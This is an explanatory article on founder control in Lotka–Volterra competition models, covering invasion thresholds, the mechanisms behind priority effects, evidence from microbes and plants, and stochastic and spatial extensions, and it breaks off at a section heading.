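A11 and A12 are the amounts by which one incumbent and one challenger, respectively, lower the incumbent's growth rate per head. A21 and A22 are the corresponding effects on the challenger. A population living alone stops growing when its crowding term equals r, so K1 = r1/A11 and K2 = r2/A22. If r2 rises and these four effects stay fixed, K2 rises in the same proportion.

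The scaled coefficients follow by substitution:

a12 = (A12/A22)·(r2/r1)

a21 = (A21/A11)·(r1/r2)

Founder control holds only while the ratio of growth rates, r1/r2, lies between A11/A21 and A12/A22. If the challenger grows too slowly, the incumbent wins whatever the starting numbers, and if it grows too fast, the challenger does. *Disentangling the effects of external perturbations on coexistence and priority effects* (Song, Rohr and colleagues, 2020) states the same condition in terms of r2/r1.

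With A11 = A22 = 1, A21 = 1.5, A12 = 3, r1 = 1 and populations counted in thousands, the place holds 1,000 incumbents, and founder control holds while r2 is between 1/3 and 1.5. At r2 = 1, the scaled coefficients are the familiar 3 and 1.5. The table gives numerical solutions for other values of r2.

| r2 | K2 | a12 | a21 | Challengers needed against 1,000 incumbents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 300 | 0.9 | 5.0 | No number is enough |
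| 0.8 | 800 | 2.4 | 1.88 | About 440 |
| 1.0 | 1,000 | 3.0 | 1.50 | 250 |
| 1.2 | 1,200 | 3.6 | 1.25 | About 120 |
| 1.4 | 1,400 | 4.2 | 1.07 | About 32 |
| 1.6 | 1,600 | 4.8 | 0.94 | Any number |

A 20% rise in the challenger's growth rate halves the threshold here. When the carrying capacity stayed fixed, a 100% rise increased it by almost half. The difference comes from K2. With equal growth rates, the threshold in individuals is

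K1·(α21·K1 − K2)/(α12·K2 − K1)

where the raw coefficients are α12 = 3 and α21 = 1.5. If K2 alone rises from 1,000 to 1,200, this formula gives 115 challengers. If r2 rises with it, the threshold is 121. Nearly all of the fall is therefore due to capacity, and the faster pace takes a little of it back.

The incumbent loses its protection once K2 exceeds α21·K1, which is 1,500 in this example, because a21 = α21·K1/K2 then drops below one. A challenger whose capacity is above this threshold can invade from a single individual, at least in equations that leave out chance, and one below it can't, however fast it grows. The protection also ends if the incumbent's own capacity shrinks enough. With K2 at 1,000, this happens once K1 falls below 667. *In vitro competition between two transmissible cancers* applies the condition to two lines of tumour cells from Tasmanian devils. Starting numbers decide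 between the lines only if each line's carrying capacity exceeds the number of its cells that would stop the other from growing.

A challenger that can win from any starting number may still win slowly. With r2 = 1.6, it grows at 1.6 − 1.5 = 0.1 per unit of time among 1,000 incumbents, a sixteenth of its rate in an empty place. At that rate it takes about 46 units of time to multiply a hundredfold, and meanwhile the incumbent would seem to be competing successfully.

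Blanchard, Celik and Lu (2014), in *Extinction, coexistence, and localized patterns of a bacterial population with contact-dependent inhibition*, found a similar window in a model of bacteria that inject toxins into cells they touch. Making the toxin takes energy, so the strain that carries it grows more slowly than the strain without it. In their equations, too, a higher growth rate brings a higher carrying capacity. If c is the extra harm from the toxin, and the cells are well mixed, starting numbers decide the winner only while the toxin-free strain grows between 1 and 1 + c times as fast as its rival. When it grew twice as fast, it always won if c was 0.5, but if c was 2 the winner depended on starting numbers. These results come from a model, but Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment with a different kind of toxin, which spreads through the liquid, in which starting concentrations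 did determine which strain died out.

### Do growth rates have a role of their own?

Ecologists disagree about how to describe all this. The fitness ratio f, written with carrying capacities, contains no growth rates, and Song and colleagues cite a claim by Chesson that intrinsic growth rates don't seem to play a fundamental role in coexistence. Their reply is that the growth rates are still there, inside the scaled quantities. In terms of the four crowding effects, the same fitness ratio is

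f = (r2/r1)·√((A12/A22)/(A21/A11))

For two species, the dispute is more about which quantities can change separately in nature than about the mathematics. The carrying capacities and raw coefficients are enough to determine which end states are stable, without r1 or r2. But a change in the weather may alter how fast plants grow without altering how strongly they shade each other, and then the capacities depend on the growth rates and can't replace them. With three or more species, even the mathematical point fails because, as Song and colleagues note, scaled coefficients alone no longer determine the dynamics.

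They also warn that ecologists use the term "competition strength" both for effects like A21 and for those effects divided by a growth rate. Confusing the two leads to the same kind of error as judging founder control by raw coefficients. In the last row of the table above, for example, A12 and A21 both exceed the species' effects on themselves, yet the challenger wins from any starting numbers.

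Song and colleagues measure how much growth rates can vary before founder control ends. They plot r1 on one axis and r2 on the other, so that each ratio of growth rates is a direction from the origin, and founder control occupies a wedge of directions. In the example, the wedge runs from a ratio r2/r1 of 1/3 to one of 1.5, which is 38 of the 90 degrees. Starting from equal growth rates, the challenger has to become only 50% faster to end founder control, while the incumbent would have to become three times as fast as the challenger.

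For a given niche overlap, the wedge is widest when A21/A11 equals A12/A22, which makes f equal to r2/r1. But a pair best withstands changes in the strength of competition when f is one, so it can't have both the widest wedge and the greatest tolerance of those changes unless the two growth rates are equal. Song and colleagues found that this trade-off is weaker under founder control than under coexistence.

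They then looked at 18 species of annual plants from serpentine soils in California. Earlier experimenters had sown each species among different densities of each competitor and estimated growth rates and competitive effects from the number of seeds. In most pairs, f was close to the ratio of growth rates, whether the estimates implied coexistence or priority effects. Song and colleagues read this as a sign that the communities are at their most tolerant of changes in growth rates. They advise caution because nobody had observed some of the pairs together in the field.

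If f is close to r2/r1, the two species' effects on each other, relative to self-limitation, must be about equal, so any fitness advantage comes mainly from a higher growth rate. For these plants, at least, the case where fast growth weakens the incumbent's protection seems more relevant than the case where it changes only the pace of competition. The data don't show why the effects are so nearly equal, and the communities' adaptation to changing growth rates need not be the cause.

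### Deaths that fall on both populations

Faster growth can also bring an advantage when something removes individuals of both species at the same rate. Let that rate be D. The incumbent's net growth rate falls to r1 − D and its carrying capacity to K1·(1 − D/r1), and the same happens to the challenger with r2. The capacity of the slower grower shrinks by a larger share. According to the formula in *Mortality causes universal changes in microbial community composition* (2019), by Abreu, Friedman and colleagues, the incumbent's scaled effect on the challenger becomes

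a21·(1 − D/r1)/(1 − D/r2)

which falls as D rises if the challenger grows faster. The challenger's effect on the incumbent rises by the inverse factor.

In the same example, a21 = 1.5 and the challenger grows twice as fast as the incumbent. When the death rate D reaches half of r1, the formula gives 1.5·0.5/0.75 = 1, so the incumbent loses its protection. On its own, the incumbent could survive a death rate up to twice as high. Without these deaths, the challenger's faster growth raised the threshold against a full incumbent from 0.25 to 0.36.

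Abreu and colleagues tested the prediction with five species of soil bacteria. They grew the species in pairs for 24 hours, moved a small part of each culture into fresh medium, and repeated this for seven days. They varied the share discarded each day, which acted as the death rate, from 90% to 99.9999%. When they diluted the cultures only tenfold, the slower grower excluded the faster one in seven of the ten pairs, and the other three pairs coexisted. Heavier dilution favoured the faster grower. *Microbial communities display alternative stable states in a fluctuating environment* describes the same reversal for a slow and a fast *Pseudomonas*. From every starting mixture, the slow species won at tenfold dilution and the fast one won at ten-thousandfold dilution.

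In one pair, the slow-growing *Pseudomonas veronii* excluded the faster-growing *Pseudomonas citronellolis* at low dilution and lost to it at high dilution. At intermediate dilution the pair showed founder control, so the winner depended on the starting mixture. As dilution increased within this range, the faster species needed a smaller share of the starting mixture to win.

The results did not fully match the model. At hundredfold dilution, when *P. citronellolis* started with a large majority, *P. veronii* survived as a small minority instead of dying out. Depending on the starting mix, the species therefore either coexisted or one excluded the other, a combination that the Lotka–Volterra equations don't allow. The experiments changed the death rate but not the species' growth rates, so they support the prediction that shared deaths help a fast grower. The prediction that a faster challenger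 needs more individuals against a full, undisturbed incumbent still rests on the mathematics. Testing it would take two strains with the same carrying capacity and the same scaled effects on a rival, one of which grows faster than the other.

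## What makes two populations harm each other more than themselves, and how common is it?

Under founder control, each species suppresses the other more than itself. This is surprising if species compete only by sharing resources, because members of the same species need the same things in the same proportions and should compete most with each other. Founder control therefore needs a mechanism that does more harm to the other species, and biologists know several. In two laboratory tests of microbes, about two fifths of the pairings fitted founder control, but surveys of plants mostly suggest that species suppress themselves more than each other.

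### One shared resource

Suppose two species need the same resource and affect each other only by using it up. Each has a break-even level, the amount of the resource at which its births balance its deaths. Ecologists call this level R*, following David Tilman. An established population grows until it has reduced the resource to its own R*. A few newcomers of the other species can then increase only if their R* is lower.

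Founder control would require each species, when established first, to hold the resource below the other's R*. Each R* would then have to be lower than the other, which is impossible. The species with the lower R* wins regardless of the starting populations.

Suppose the resource level R runs from 0 (none left) to 1 (untouched), and that the incumbent grows at R − 0.2 per head and the challenger at 2R − 0.6. In an empty place, the challenger grows at 1.4 and the incumbent at 0.8. But the incumbent keeps growing until R falls to 0.2, while the challenger stops at 0.3. A full incumbent population holds R at 0.2, where a few challengers would have a growth rate of −0.2. A full challenger population holds R at 0.3, where a few incumbents would still grow at 0.1, so the slower-growing incumbent wins whichever species arrives first.

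Volterra's equations for a single food gave the same result, since the product of his two competition coefficients was always one. The R* argument holds without his linear relationships, as long as the resource is supplied steadily, growth rises with the amount of the resource, and neither species affects the other in any other way.

Early species can affect later ones in two ways, which Stroud, Delory and colleagues (2024) distinguish in *Priority effects transcend scales and disciplines in biology*. In niche preemption, early species use up what later ones need. In niche modification, they change what kinds of species can live there. When species compete for one resource, preemption can delay a better competitor but can't keep it out permanently.

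### Two resources

With two resources, each species can take away what its rival needs most. Volterra's method extends easily to this case. Suppose that removing one unit of food A lowers the incumbent's growth rate by 3 (in some small unit) and the challenger's by 1, while removing one unit of food B lowers the incumbent's by 1 and the challenger's by 3. The incumbent then depends mainly on A and the challenger on B. Suppose also that each incumbent eats 1 unit of A and 2 of B, and each challenger eats 2 of A and 1 of B.

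Each incumbent lowers its own species' growth rate by 3·1 + 1·2 = 5, and each challenger lowers the incumbent species' growth rate by 3·2 + 1·1 = 7. Likewise, the challenger species' growth rate falls by 5 for each challenger and 7 for each incumbent. With equal intrinsic growth rates, both scaled coefficients are therefore 7/5 = 1.4, and founder control holds. If the two species swapped diets but kept their needs, both coefficients would be 5/7, about 0.71, and the species would coexist.

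The general rule comes from multiplying out the same sums. Let s and t be a species' sensitivity to losing a unit of A and of B, and let h and k be the amounts of A and B that one individual eats, with subscripts for the species. In the notation of the four crowding effects,

A12·A21 − A11·A22 = (s1·t2 − t1·s2)·(k1·h2 − h1·k2)

Founder control requires the left side to be positive. If the incumbent depends relatively more on A, the first bracket is positive, so the second must be positive too, which means the challenger eats relatively more A. In the example, the brackets are 8 and 3, and their product is 24, which equals 49 − 25.

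The formula also suggests why founder control may be uncommon. If each species eats the two foods in the same proportions in which it depends on them, the brackets have opposite signs (or are both zero), so founder control is impossible. At least one species must eat a lot of a food that matters less to its own growth. Grainger and colleagues cite earlier work that found such a pattern, and they suspect that nectar yeasts may compete in a similar way, through differences in which of 22 amino acids each species uses and needs.

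### Toxins

A species that makes a toxin and is immune to it does more harm to its rival but no more to itself. With enough toxin, even a slower-growing strain can hold its place once it is numerous, as in the model by Blanchard and colleagues.

A toxin's protection depends on having enough producers to make a lethal dose, but making it burdens each producer however many there are. A toxin therefore helps an incumbent more than a challenger. Where the cells don't mix, a small clump of producers may still poison its immediate neighbours.

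### Changes to the shared environment

Some species make their surroundings better for themselves and worse for others without any poison. Ratzke and Gore (2018), in *Modifying and reacting to the environmental pH can drive bacterial interactions*, showed this with acidity. They grew 119 soil bacteria on glucose and urea, and nearly all of them made the medium more acidic or more alkaline. They chose two species from a strain library: *Lactobacillus plantarum*, which produces lactic acid and prefers acid conditions, and *Corynebacterium ammoniagenes*, which turns urea into ammonia and prefers alkaline ones. They grew the two together and moved a hundredth of the culture into fresh medium each day. Whichever species started out abundant drove the other extinct.

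When Ratzke and Gore left out the glucose and urea, the bacteria no longer changed the acidity, and the two species coexisted whatever their starting numbers. This is unusually direct evidence that the changes in acidity had made the outcome depend on starting numbers.

The bacteria depart from the Lotka–Volterra equations in two ways. First, in Ratzke and Gore's model of the pair, the winner depends on the starting acidity as well as the starting numbers, so the state of the environment when a challenger arrives can matter as much as the number of challengers. Second, the bacteria help their own kind. Even without a rival, *C. ammoniagenes* died out if the culture started with too few cells to make the medium alkaline enough for them to survive the daily dilution. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, in which a population shrinks if it is below a minimum size. In the Lotka–Volterra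 equations, a population on its own always grows from small numbers.

A species doesn't always protect itself by changing its environment. *Pseudomonas veronii* makes the medium alkaline but prefers acid, and in Ratzke and Gore's cultures it killed itself off. *Serratia marcescens* acidifies the medium more than it can tolerate. In a sufficiently buffered medium, *S. marcescens* could keep *P. veronii* alive. Ratzke and Gore tested four kinds of pairing, and either species could win only when each improved the medium for itself and spoiled it for the other.

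Plants alter the soil around their roots by releasing chemicals and changing which microbes live there. If a species' soil suits it and harms its rivals, the feedback works as acidity did for the two bacteria, and Stroud and colleagues list it among the causes of priority effects. But a meta-analysis of 38 studies and 150 plant species found that soil feedback mostly harmed the plants that caused it, was about as strong as competition between species, and was worse for the stronger competitors. This harm adds to a species' effect on itself, which lowers the scaled coefficients and favours coexistence.

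### Interference with mating

Species or strains that can interbreed may harm each other by producing poor offspring, and the rarer one suffers more. If two strains mate at random and one makes up 10% of the adults, nine in ten of its matings are with the other strain, compared with one in ten for the common strain. If hybrid eggs survive half as well as pure ones, the rare strain gets 55% of its possible offspring (0.1 + 0.9·0.5) and the common one gets 95%. At equal numbers, both would get 75%.

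Ekrem, de Vries and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal niche differentiation often leads to priority effects rather than coexistence*, modelled this in the marine midge *Clunio marinus*. The larvae grow in the sea, and the adults live for only a few hours, mating and laying eggs at the lowest low tides, which come at full and new moon. Some strains emerge once a month, at one of these phases, while others emerge at both. A fortnightly strain meets a monthly one at every second emergence, and their hybrids tend to emerge when the tide is too high or few mates are around.

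The model follows the larvae week by week. Crowding lowers their survival, and hybrid eggs are less viable. Ekrem and colleagues varied the harm from hybridisation and the benefit of spending longer in the water, and they compared larvae that all share one food supply with larvae that switch to another as they age. Most of these factors favoured the more common strain and led to priority effects. The strains coexisted only when the larvae switched food supply at the right time.

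The result contradicts biologists' common expectation that species active at different times coexist more easily. It also conflicts with observations of the midge, whose strains appear to coexist in nature. Either the real larvae change their food supply at the right age, or the model leaves out something else that lets the strains coexist. The study shows that interference with mating can cause founder control, but it does not document a case in the field.

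### How often microbes show it

The direct test for founder control is to check whether each population can invade the other when rare. Microbiologists in Wisconsin did this with 18 strains of soil bacteria, nearly all of them *Streptomyces*, a genus that makes many antibiotics. Thirteen came from a single soil sample, most of them from neighbouring grains.

The microbiologists grew each resident strain to its equilibrium and added about 100 spores or cells of the invader, typically less than 0.1% of the resident's numbers. The mixture grew for 12 days on a thin layer of agar. They then moved a fiftieth of the spores to fresh agar and repeated this once, for three rounds of growth in total. They counted an invader as successful if it made up at least 1% of the community at the end. Most successful invaders had almost completely replaced the resident after one or two rounds.

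Among the 153 pairs formed by 18 strains, there were 63 (41%) in which neither strain could invade the other. In seven pairs, each strain could invade the other and both survived to the end. Six of those seven included the only strain from a different genus. In the remaining pairs, only one strain could invade. Repeating 32 competitions with one strain produced only one disagreement. But every invader started at about the same tiny number, so the experiment doesn't show the threshold starting number for any pair. An incumbent that could resist 100 cells might have lost to 1,000 or resisted a million.

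The strains fell into a rough ranking. If one strain could invade a second and the second could invade a third, the first could usually invade the third, and no three strains formed a loop in which each could invade the next. Six strains tied at the top, and none of them could invade any of the other five. A strain's rank was unrelated to its growth rate or yield, so fast growth did not make a strain better at invading or harder to invade in this set-up.

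Antibiotics explained part of the pattern. A strain hardly ever invaded another that could inhibit it. Surprisingly, among pairs of similar rank, strains that inhibited their rivals were less likely to invade them, which fits the idea that producing a toxin wastes energy when the producer is rare. Founder control was more common in pairs where one strain inhibited the other, but many pairs with founder control had no measurable inhibition. In those pairs, the inhibition may have been too weak to detect, or cells of the same strain may have cooperated, for instance by releasing enzymes that digest food outside the cell, which works well only when the cells are crowded.

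Founder control was similarly common among the nectar yeasts that Grainger and colleagues tested. They paired four strains in artificial nectar at two sugar concentrations and three levels of acidity. In four of the 36 combinations, one of the strains couldn't grow even on its own. Of the other 32, 13 showed founder control, 19 had the same winner whichever came first, and none showed coexistence. The sampling error was large, and only six of the 13 cases, or 19% of the 32, were clear enough to rule out the other outcome statistically.

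The strains had a strict ranking that didn't change with the nectar. A weaker strain never invaded a stronger one, but in the 13 cases a weaker strain that arrived first kept the stronger one out. High sugar made this more likely because it narrowed the fitness differences while niche overlap stayed about the same. Less acid nectar reduced both the overlap and the fitness differences, so founder control became neither more nor less common. Sugar and acidity vary among flowers, so the same two yeasts could show founder control in one flower and not in another.

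If the resident has already eaten all the food, an invader will fail whatever the competition coefficients are. To rule out this false positive, Grainger and colleagues replenished the amino acids during the experiment and, in a separate trial, added large amounts. This reversed only a few of the cases, so exhausted food can't explain most of them.

### How often plants show it

Plant ecologists usually calculate which species would win from measured competition coefficients instead of waiting for one to disappear. Adler, Smull and colleagues (2018), in *Competition and coexistence in plant communities*, screened more than 5,400 publications and found only 39 studies that had measured competition both within and between species. Both effects were harmful in 67% of the pairs, and in those pairs competition within species was on average four to five times as strong as competition between them.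 Most of the other pairs were even further from founder control, because the plants were harmed only by their own species and benefited from the other.

Adler and colleagues had all four coefficients for 136 pairs, so they could calculate the niche overlap ρ. Its mean was 0.21, and 77% of the values were below one. Founder control requires ρ above one, so it was possible in at most 23% of these pairs, and differences in fitness probably rule it out in some of those.

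In *Niche differences, not fitness differences, explain predicted coexistence across ecological groups*, Buche, Spaak and colleagues (2022) collected 29 data sets on phytoplankton, bacteria and yeasts, annual plants and perennial plants, and calculated the niche difference for 953 pairs. In Lotka–Volterra terms this is 1 − ρ, so a negative value means that overlap exceeds one. The value was positive in most pairs, where each species limited itself more than its rival limited it. Negative values were much less common, and in most of those pairs the fitness difference was so large that the same species won from any start. Founder control can therefore occur in only part of that minority.

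The typical pair with founder control in these data was close to the boundary. The median niche difference among these pairs was −0.26, an overlap of about 1.26. At that overlap, either species would win from any start if it had a 26% fitness advantage.

Buche and colleagues also found that about 40% of the pairs clustered near a niche difference of zero and about as many near one. The pairs in the first cluster compete almost as strongly with each other as with themselves, so a modest increase in the harm between species could make founder control possible. The two clusters were much the same for microbes and plants and for field and laboratory work, which is odd if the choice of organism accounts for most of the difference between the surveys. Buche and colleagues could not explain this pattern.

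Grainger and colleagues report that in earlier tests of coexistence theory, an average of 17% of interactions had an overlap greater than one. Ecologists studying coexistence usually dropped these pairs from the rest of their analysis, so some of the evidence on founder control is in existing data sets that nobody has examined for it.

### Why the estimates disagree

The choice of organisms matters, even though Buche and colleagues' broad groups didn't separate the clusters. Both laboratory tests used close relatives with similar needs, and the soil bacteria specialize in attacking competitors with chemicals. Adler and colleagues' plants were mostly common species that grew in the same place. Under founder control, one of the two species disappears from a well-mixed site, so surveys of species living side by side tend to miss such pairs. The ecologist Joseph Connell called this "the ghost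 of competition past". Buche and colleagues acknowledge that their data also over-represent species that live together.

Tuck (2018) suggests that competition also sorts plant species that live together, pushing each into the spots within a site where it competes best. A species' neighbours there are mostly its own kind, so ecologists who measure undisturbed vegetation will estimate strong competition within species and weak competition between them. They will also underestimate how much a species would spread if its competitors vanished. This sorting could hide founder control in a field survey.

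Experiments that change plant densities give higher overlaps. The average in Adler and colleagues' experimental studies was 0.37. A later set of 97 pairs of Californian annual plants, which they discuss but left out of the main analysis, averaged 0.85. That average is still below one, but some of the pairs could be above one.

Uniform conditions also raise the estimates. In the field, one species can do better on wet ground and another on dry, or one in cool years and another in warm ones. A culture tube or a greenhouse removes most of these chances to avoid each other. Ratzke and Gore's bacteria all lived in the same liquid, so neither species had a refuge from the other's acid or ammonia. Adler and colleagues found somewhat higher overlaps in greenhouses than in the field, though the evidence for the difference was weak. In nine of the comparisons they collected, all from greenhouses, a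 plant benefited from its own species and suffered from the other, which clearly favors founder control.

On the other hand, the model assumes uniform conditions. An experiment in a tube tests whether the mechanism exists and how strong it is, while a field survey estimates how often it still has an effect amid everything else that happens outdoors. The 41% for soil bacteria on agar therefore can't be taken as the rate in soil, let alone among species in general. But the bacteria came from neighbouring grains of that soil, so the plant surveys can't show that founder control is rare in all natural communities either. In *Priority Effects and Nonhierarchical Competition Shape Species Composition*, Uricchio, Daws and colleagues (2019) found that priority effects helped determine which species lived in an invaded grassland. They note that invaded communities may be far from equilibrium. Pairs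 with founder control should be easier to find in such places, where exclusion may still be under way.

Estimates also depend on the method of calculation and the growth model. Buche and colleagues count eleven methods for measuring niche and fitness differences, and *Different measures of niche and fitness differences tell different tales* concludes that the choice of method affects the results. Armitage (2024) reanalysed a plant experiment on changing rainfall and found that its predictions of which species would coexist were sensitive to the growth model. Once he included measurement uncertainty in the predictions, most of the predicted shifts had fairly weak support. A scaled coefficient estimated at 1.1 may well be 0.9, and that difference determines whether an incumbent has any protection.

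### Experiments too short to show exclusion

Exclusion takes many generations, and few experiments on slow-breeding organisms last that long. In *Bridging theory and experiments of priority effects*, Zou and Rudolf (2023) compiled 268 studies of priority effects and could compare the experiment's length with the organisms' generation time in 257. Of these, 109 (42%) lasted one generation or less and 121 (47%) lasted more than five. Almost all the studies shorter than five generations used slow breeders such as plants, fish and amphibians, while most of the longer ones used fast breeders such as microbes and plankton.

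Within one generation, an early species can't build up a numerical lead by reproducing, so the population dynamics that produce founder control have hardly begun. An experiment that short could also record the wrong winner, because a challenger that goes on to displace a full incumbent population shrinks at first. Ecologists therefore mostly predict long-term outcomes for slow species from models, using coefficients measured over a season or so. Buche and colleagues warn that their own predictions hold only while the processes in the short experiments remain the important ones. For example, Adler and colleagues point out that harmful soil feedback takes time to build up, so a short experiment may underestimate how much a plant species limits itself. That would make founder control look more common than it is.

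The short studies do show early arrivals harming late ones, but often through a mechanism other than founder control. Coral reef fish that settle first become more aggressive towards newcomers. Dragonfly and damselfly larvae that arrive early grow large enough to eat those that arrive later. In these cases, individuals' effects on each other depend on the time between arrivals, whereas the Lotka–Volterra equations keep those effects constant and let only population sizes change. Zou and Rudolf call the first kind of priority effect trait-dependent and the second, which includes founder control, frequency-dependent.

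They describe the first kind by replacing the constant α12 in a competition model with a function of how much earlier one species arrives. Since both coefficients can now change with the timing, so can the niche overlap and the fitness ratio. A longer head start can gradually move a pair from one of the four outcomes to another, including coexistence. Under founder control, by contrast, a head start matters only because it lets the incumbent build up its numbers, and a late challenger can overcome it by arriving in large enough numbers. Numbers alone may not be enough if the incumbents have also become bigger or more aggressive.

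*Order of arrival promotes coexistence via spatial niche preemption*, a preprint, reports an experiment with two species of spider mite on tomato plants in which the order of arrival mattered but did not produce founder control. Over two generations, arriving first did not lead to each species excluding the other. When the weaker competitor, *Tetranychus urticae*, arrived first, the measurements predicted that the two would coexist.

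## Do starting numbers still decide when chance and space matter?

Starting numbers still decide the winner, but less strictly. In finite populations, the species on the losing side of the separatrix can win by chance, though it rarely does unless the start is close to that line or the populations are small. When individuals meet only their neighbours, total numbers matter much less than which species advances at the border between them and whether that species holds a large enough area somewhere.

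### Births, deaths and encounters one at a time

The Lotka–Volterra equations treat a population as a smooth quantity, so the same start always leads to the same winner. Függer, Nowak and Rybicki (2024) count individuals instead in *Majority consensus thresholds in competitive Lotka–Volterra populations*. They were motivated by biologists who want to build pairs of bacterial strains in which the more numerous strain reliably takes over, because this would turn a small difference in numbers into a clear signal.

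In the model, each individual gives birth at rate β and dies at rate δ. Each pair of individuals from different species has a deadly encounter at rate α. If there are a individuals of one species and b of the other, births happen at total rate β·(a + b), deaths at δ·(a + b) and encounters at α·a·b. After a random wait, one event happens, and the chance that it is of a given kind is proportional to that kind's total rate. This repeats until one species is gone.

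The model has two versions. In one, an encounter between members of different species kills one of them, and each is equally likely to die. In the other, it kills both, as when a bacterium bursts to release its toxin. Members of the same species don't kill each other in either version, so this is the most extreme form of founder control. In the corresponding deterministic equations, a species with a majority of just one individual would win.

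### How large a lead is enough

Függer and colleagues estimate how large a lead the initial majority needs to win with probability at least 1 − 1/n, where n is the total starting number. If an encounter kills one of the two individuals, the required lead grows at least as fast as √n and no faster than √(n·log n). If it kills both, the required lead grows at least as fast as √(log n) and no faster than the square of log n. The proofs don't determine the constant factors, so these formulas give the lead's growth with n but not its exact size.

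A case without births or other deaths shows where the difference comes from. Suppose 60 individuals face 40, and each encounter kills one of the two, decided by a fair coin toss. The minority wins if 60 of the majority die before 40 of its own, so at least 60 of the first 99 tosses must go its way. The probability of that is about 2.2%. With a start of 51 against 49, the minority wins 42% of the time.

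If each encounter between the species kills one individual from each, a population of 60 facing 40 has 20 left after 40 encounters. The lead never changes, so a lead of one is enough for the majority to win.

In the version where one individual dies, the coin tosses also determine how large a lead the majority needs to win with probability 1 − 1/n.

| Total starting number | Lead needed | Majority's share of the start |
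|---|---|---|
| 100 | 24 | 62% |
| 10,000 | about 370 | 51.9% |
| 1,000,000 | about 4,750 | 50.2% |

The lead a species needs to outweigh luck grows with the total population, but becomes a smaller share of it. In a population of a million, luck can therefore overturn only a nearly even start.

Once births and deaths are put back, luck also affects the version in which both individuals die, but only a little. The encounter rate depends on the product of the two populations, while the rate of births and deaths depends on their sum, so encounters are far more frequent while both species are numerous. When the rarer species has m members left, the chance that the next event is a birth or a death is at most roughly proportional to 1/m. These chances add up to something proportional to log n over all the values of m on the way to extinction. The lead therefore drifts by only a few steps, whereas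 in the other version it takes a random step at every encounter.

Függer and colleagues state their upper bound of √(n·log n) for unequal rivals too, but their argument works only if each encounter is equally likely to kill a member of either species. If members of the majority die in six encounters out of ten, the majority needs about 60% of the starting individuals to have an even chance of winning, however large n is. This is the same threshold as in the deterministic model, except that chance makes the outcome uncertain within a margin of order √n around it.

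Competition within species makes luck more important. If members of the same species kill each other as readily as they kill rivals, both scaled coefficients equal one, which is the edge of founder control. Függer and colleagues prove that in this case, when encounters kill both individuals, each species' chance of winning is exactly its share of the starting population. A minority that starts with 40 against 60 wins 40% of the time, and one that starts with 1 against 99 wins 1% of the time.

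Real cases of founder control lie between these two extremes, and Függer and colleagues leave open how the required lead changes from one to the other. The speed of the feedback gives some indication. With equal growth rates r and both scaled coefficients equal to a, a small lead near the saddle point grows at a rate of r·(a − 1)/(a + 1). If r is 1, the lead doubles in about 1.4 units of time when a is 3 but takes about 15 when a is 1.1, which leaves about ten times as long for chance births and deaths to reverse it.

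In the deterministic equations, a challenger whose a21 is below one can invade from any starting number, but chance can still wipe out a lone newcomer. In Badali and Zilman's model, each individual has a constant birth rate and crowding raises its death rate. They found that a lone invader's chance of success falls linearly as niche overlap rises. A newcomer among a full population of incumbents has a death rate of a21 times its birth rate, so its descendants survive with a probability of about 1 − a21. If a21 is 0.94, as for the fastest challenger in the earlier table with a rising carrying capacity, about 94% of lone arrivals fail. If newcomers kept arriving, one would eventually succeed.

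If a21 exceeds one, the newcomer's death rate is higher than its birth rate, so its descendants can pass the threshold only through a run of luck. That run must be longer in a place that can hold more individuals.

### A border between two species

In all these models, every individual can meet every other. To drop this assumption, mathematicians let the populations vary from place to place and add a term for movement:

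∂u/∂t = D1·∂²u/∂x² + r1·u·(1 − u − a12·v)

∂v/∂t = D2·∂²v/∂x² + r2·v·(1 − v − a21·u)

Here x is position along a line, and D1 and D2 measure how fast individuals of each species wander at random. The new term lowers a population where it is denser than its surroundings and raises it where it is sparser.

Suppose the incumbent fills the left half of a long strip of land and the challenger the right half. Far from the border nothing changes, because a few strays of either species die out among the other. Near the border the two mix in a zone called a front, which settles into a fixed shape and moves at a constant speed. Robert Gardner and Yukio Kan-on proved in the 1980s and 1990s that such a front exists and that each set of parameters allows only one speed.

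If the two species are identical in every parameter, the front between them stands still, because a front can have only one speed. Suppose the incumbent is on the left and the front moves right, so that the incumbent gains ground. Because the species are identical, a front with the challenger on the left would also move right. The mirror image of that second front has the incumbent on the left and moves left. A front with the incumbent on the left would then have two different speeds, which is impossible unless the speed is zero.

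If the front does move, its direction determines which species ends up with a long strip of land, whatever the starting totals. A challenger that holds the last tenth of the strip takes the rest if the front moves towards the incumbent. But it gains ground at a constant rate, not exponentially, so a strip twice as long takes about twice as long to cross.

### Which way the front moves

Kan-on also proved that raising a given competition coefficient always shifts the front's speed in the same direction. The more the challenger harms the incumbent, the more the speed shifts in the challenger's favor. When the two species have equal mobility and growth rates, the front stands still if a12 equals a21, so the species with the stronger scaled effect on its rival advances.

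The effects of mobility and growth proved much harder to establish. Jong-Shenq Guo and Ying-Chih Lin found explicit conditions that determine which species advances for some parameter values. Léo Girardin and Grégoire Nadin showed that if two species differ only in mobility, the more mobile one advances when competition is extremely strong. Kenne's 2026 preprint, *Complete characterization of the sign of the wave speed*, extends this result to every strength of competition that gives founder control.

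This is surprising, because a species that wanders more loses more individuals on the wrong side of the border. But these strays also harm the residents there. According to Girardin, whose account Kenne follows, exploring hostile territory at random benefits a species even when many of the explorers die. The result depends on the land being uniform. Earlier mathematicians had shown that the slower species wins where some places are better than others and individuals harm their rivals exactly as much as their own kind. Biologists usually explain this by the slower species staying in the good places.

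*Propagation Direction of Bistable Traveling Fronts in the Lotka–Volterra Competition–Diffusion System* (Ma, Xiao and Zhou, 2026), also a preprint, covers unequal growth rates and unequal coefficients too. The front's direction depends on the two coefficients and one other number, the mobility ratio D2/D1 divided by the growth ratio r2/r1. When a12 equals a21, the challenger advances if this number is above one and retreats if it is below one. A challenger that grows twice as fast as the incumbent and is no more mobile therefore loses ground. As in a mixed population, living faster is a disadvantage, because fast-living individuals that stray across the front also die sooner.

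Ma and colleagues show that if the competition coefficients are unequal enough, they determine which species advances at any mobility and any growth rate. The challenger advances if a12 exceeds the square of a21, and the incumbent advances if a12 is no more than the square root of a21. With a21 = 1.5, these limits are 2.25 and about 1.22.

The recurring example, where a12 is 3, lies above the upper limit, and there the outcome can depend on whether the populations mix. If they mix, a challenger that grows ten times as fast as the incumbent fails to displace a full incumbent population, even when it starts with twice as many members as the place can support. On a long strip of land, the same challenger takes everything once it holds a large enough stretch, because at the front it faces only part of the incumbent population while more challengers keep arriving from behind.

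Both results apply to an existing front, where each species fills a large area on its own side. Kenne warns that the front's direction doesn't determine what happens from arbitrary starting conditions.

### Why a small group fails

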